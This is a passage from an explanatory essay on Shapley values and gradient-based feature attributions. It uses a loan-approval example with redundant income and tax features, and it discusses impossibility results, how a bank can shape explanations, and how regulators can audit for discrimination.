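Observational values are also hard to calculate. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a problem with averaging only over people in the dataset who match the known features exactly. If nobody else shares the applicant's income, age or blood pressure, learning any one feature identifies the applicant. The feature we learn first then gets all the credit, so every feature ends up with the same value, whatever the model does.

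Frye and colleagues train a second network to predict the model's output from incomplete inputs. Yeh and colleagues prove that the best possible fit to a finite dataset has the same flaw, although a sufficiently constrained network won't reach that fit. Sampling from an estimated distribution avoids the flaw but needs 10 to 100 times as many model evaluations as most other methods. Yeh and colleagues also show that a model's owner can manipulate even accurately calculated observational values by changing the model where data are rare. Their alternative, Joint Baseline Shapley, uses both the model's output and the data's density. It resists such manipulation but does not satisfy some of the usual conditions on Shapley values.

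*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses causal knowledge to decide how to fill in the unknown features. In the loan example, income determines tax, so setting a person's income also sets their tax, while setting their tax leaves their income unchanged. For the man in the table, the model that uses income gets 0.02 for income and 0 for tax, and the model that uses tax gets 0.01 for each. It makes sense that income gets some credit in the second model, because raising his income changes his tax. But setting tax alone still produces impossible applicants, and the manipulated model gets 40.02 for income and −40 for tax.

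*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the game-theoretic problem Shapley values solve doesn't match what people want from explanations, except in narrow settings.

### Three demands that conflict

Redundant features create a conflict between three reasonable demands:

- Models with the same outputs on all data get the same explanation.
- A feature gets zero if changing it never changes the model's output.
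- The attributions add up to the change in output between a baseline and the input.

Two models that ignore gender, one with the logit 0.1 × income and the other with the logit 0.25 × tax, agree on all data. We explain their outputs for a person with an income of 0.5, using a person with an income of 0.3 as the baseline. Both models' outputs rise from 0.03 at the baseline to 0.05.

The income model does not use gender or tax, so both must get zero attribution. The tax model does not use gender or income, so these must get zero too. If the two models must also have the same explanation, all three features get zero in both. But the attributions should add up to 0.02, so no explanation method can meet all three requirements.

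An explanation method can meet any two of the demands. Interventional Shapley values and integrated gradients give zero to unused features and add up correctly, but they give the two models different explanations. Observational Shapley values add up correctly and are the same for both models, but they give nonzero values to unused features.

Projecting the gradient involves the same compromise as using observational values. A single gradient has no baseline, so the third demand becomes that the explanation correctly predicts the effect of any small move along the data. The projected gradient meets this demand. It is (0, 0.086, 0.034) for both models, so tax gets a nonzero score even in a model that does not use it.

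To keep the other two demands, we can drop the requirement that attributions add up and give each feature only what the others can't supply:

g(x) − E[g(X) | all features except i]

This score depends only on the model's values on the data, and it is zero for any feature the model ignores. For the man in the table, all three models get (0.9, 0, 0), which shows the role of gender. The sum falls short by 0.02 because income and tax can each replace the other. But adding a feature that always matches gender, such as a form of address, would reduce gender's score to zero as well.

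The conflict remains even if tax records contain small errors. With errors of 0.001, the two models' outputs differ by 0.00025. But if unused features get zero and the attributions add up, switching from one model to the other moves about 0.02 of attribution from income to tax, which is 80 times the difference in outputs.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a related result about feature rankings in *The Attribution Impossibility*. If retraining a model sometimes makes income more important than tax and sometimes less, no ranking can simultaneously reflect the model, stay the same after retraining, and order every pair of features. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent had unstable rankings.

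They suggest averaging the explanations of at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie between features that the data can't separate. This helps identify which features matter in models of this kind, but it doesn't show which ones the bank's own model uses.

### Choosing an explanation for a particular use

A developer who is debugging a model usually needs to know how the whole function behaves. The gradient can distinguish the manipulated model from the original, which observational values can't do. The developer can inspect the weights, calculate gradients and test the model on altered inputs. Comparing the gradient with its projection also helps, because a large difference reveals a sensitivity that the data don't justify.

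**Changing data.** Explanations that use only today's data can't show what will happen when the data change. Suppose that the government raises the tax rate. The table gives the change in each model's logit when income rises by one unit and tax rises with it:

| Logit | Tax rate 40% | Tax rate 41% | Tax rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 × gender + 0.25 × tax | 0.1 | 0.1025 | 0.125 |
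| Manipulated model | 0.1 | −9.9 | −99.9 |

Before the change, all three models have the same observational values and the same projected gradient. For a linear model, the full gradient is enough to predict the effect of any new tax rate. For other models, the bank should create realistic applicants with the new rate and calculate their scores. This requires access to the model and some idea of what might change.

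**Scientific discovery.** A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares more about the data than about any one model. Chen and colleagues simulated this situation with real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and an artificial drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso model, which tends to select one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Observational values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they also assigned credit to genes that the model left out.

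However, the biologist can get a similar benefit by choosing a different model. An elastic net spreads weight over correlated genes, and its interventional values were about as effective as the observational ones. Fitting it took seconds, while the observational calculation took six hours.

A rejected loan applicant may want to know what would get them approved. Chen and colleagues recommend interventional values for this purpose, based on an experiment with records from the lending site LendingClub. They replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. The risk fell much further when they ranked the features by interventional values.

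This result was almost inevitable, because for a linear model the interventional value of a feature is exactly how much the logit changes when the feature moves to its average. The experiment also changed features one at a time, which real applicants often can't do. An applicant who followed the manipulated bank's gradient would have to pay less tax on the same income.

Useful advice has to be based on changes a person can make. If an applicant's income rises by 0.1, their tax rises by 0.04 and the logit by 0.01, whichever of the three models the bank uses. Predicting this requires the model's outputs for realistic applicants and some causal knowledge, because a correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that changing one feature will change another.

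In this example, though, advice about income would not help a rejected woman. Suppose the bank approves applicants with a logit above zero. A woman with the highest possible income has a logit of −0.8 and is rejected, while a man with no income has a logit of 0.9 and is approved. She can only find out that gender made the difference by comparing her result with that of a man with the same finances, and the bank has little reason to show her that comparison.

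### When the provider and the recipient have opposed interests

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) consider explanations of individual decisions, calculated after a complex model has made them. They argue that a conflict of interest makes these explanations unsuitable for holding companies to account. A bank that expects a legal challenge, for instance, has an incentive to choose an explanation that nobody can contest. The explanations can help when everyone shares a goal, such as when a company and doctors develop a diagnostic tool together.

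The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the type of classifier, so it doesn't need to build a manipulated model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ where the predictions matched. On a credit dataset, every person had more than 100 counterfactual explanations, each of which showed a change that would alter the decision. A bank could truthfully tell a woman that she would have got the loan with a higher income, without telling her that she would also have got it if she were a man.

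Disagreement between methods doesn't prove that any of them is wrong. Sarpong and Commey point out that methods often answer different questions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an explanation. A checklist would make the bank's choices visible, but the bank would still have to make them.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues also argue that checking an explanation makes it redundant. A regulator must be able to query the model to check whether an explanation is related to it, and with that access the regulator can test for discrimination directly. In the loan example, two queries are enough, one for a man and one for a woman with the same income and tax.

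A regulator cares most about how the model behaves on realistic applicants. Besides comparing matched pairs, the regulator can assemble an independent set of records and compare approval rates for men and women, or for men and women who would repay the loan. These comparisons still work when the bank uses a form of address in place of gender. They need only the model's decisions, but the records must be realistic, because an owner can program a model to behave well on artificial ones. A difference in approval rates alone doesn't show what caused it, so the regulator may need further tests.

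The regulator could prescribe the explanation method and the reference data, which would remove several of the bank's choices. The projection that Anders and colleagues propose would also reduce the bank's control over the gradient off the data, but the regulator would need a good estimate of the tangent space to use it. The bank would still choose the classifier, and even with the source code and training data, a regulator would struggle to argue that one accurate classifier is more appropriate than another.

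Günther and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2022 paper, doubt that current methods could satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation. They see some hope if developers add guarantees about smoothness or stability, but a regulator would have to check these too, since a dishonest bank could invent them.

A stronger reply is that direct tests work best when the regulator already knows what to look for. When there are hundreds of features, an explanation could suggest which ones to test. Bordt, Finck and colleagues allow for this, because they accept that a regulator's tests may resemble explanation methods as long as the regulator designs and runs them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), for example, compares both kinds of Shapley value within an auditing tool on four prediction tasks from US census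 data.

Such tools still need care when features are redundant. Caraker and colleagues warn that SHAP-based audits for proxy discrimination can reach opposite conclusions after the developer retrains the same model with a different random seed. A regulator can use an explanation to find a suspicious feature, then change that feature together with the others that normally vary with it and see whether the decisions change.
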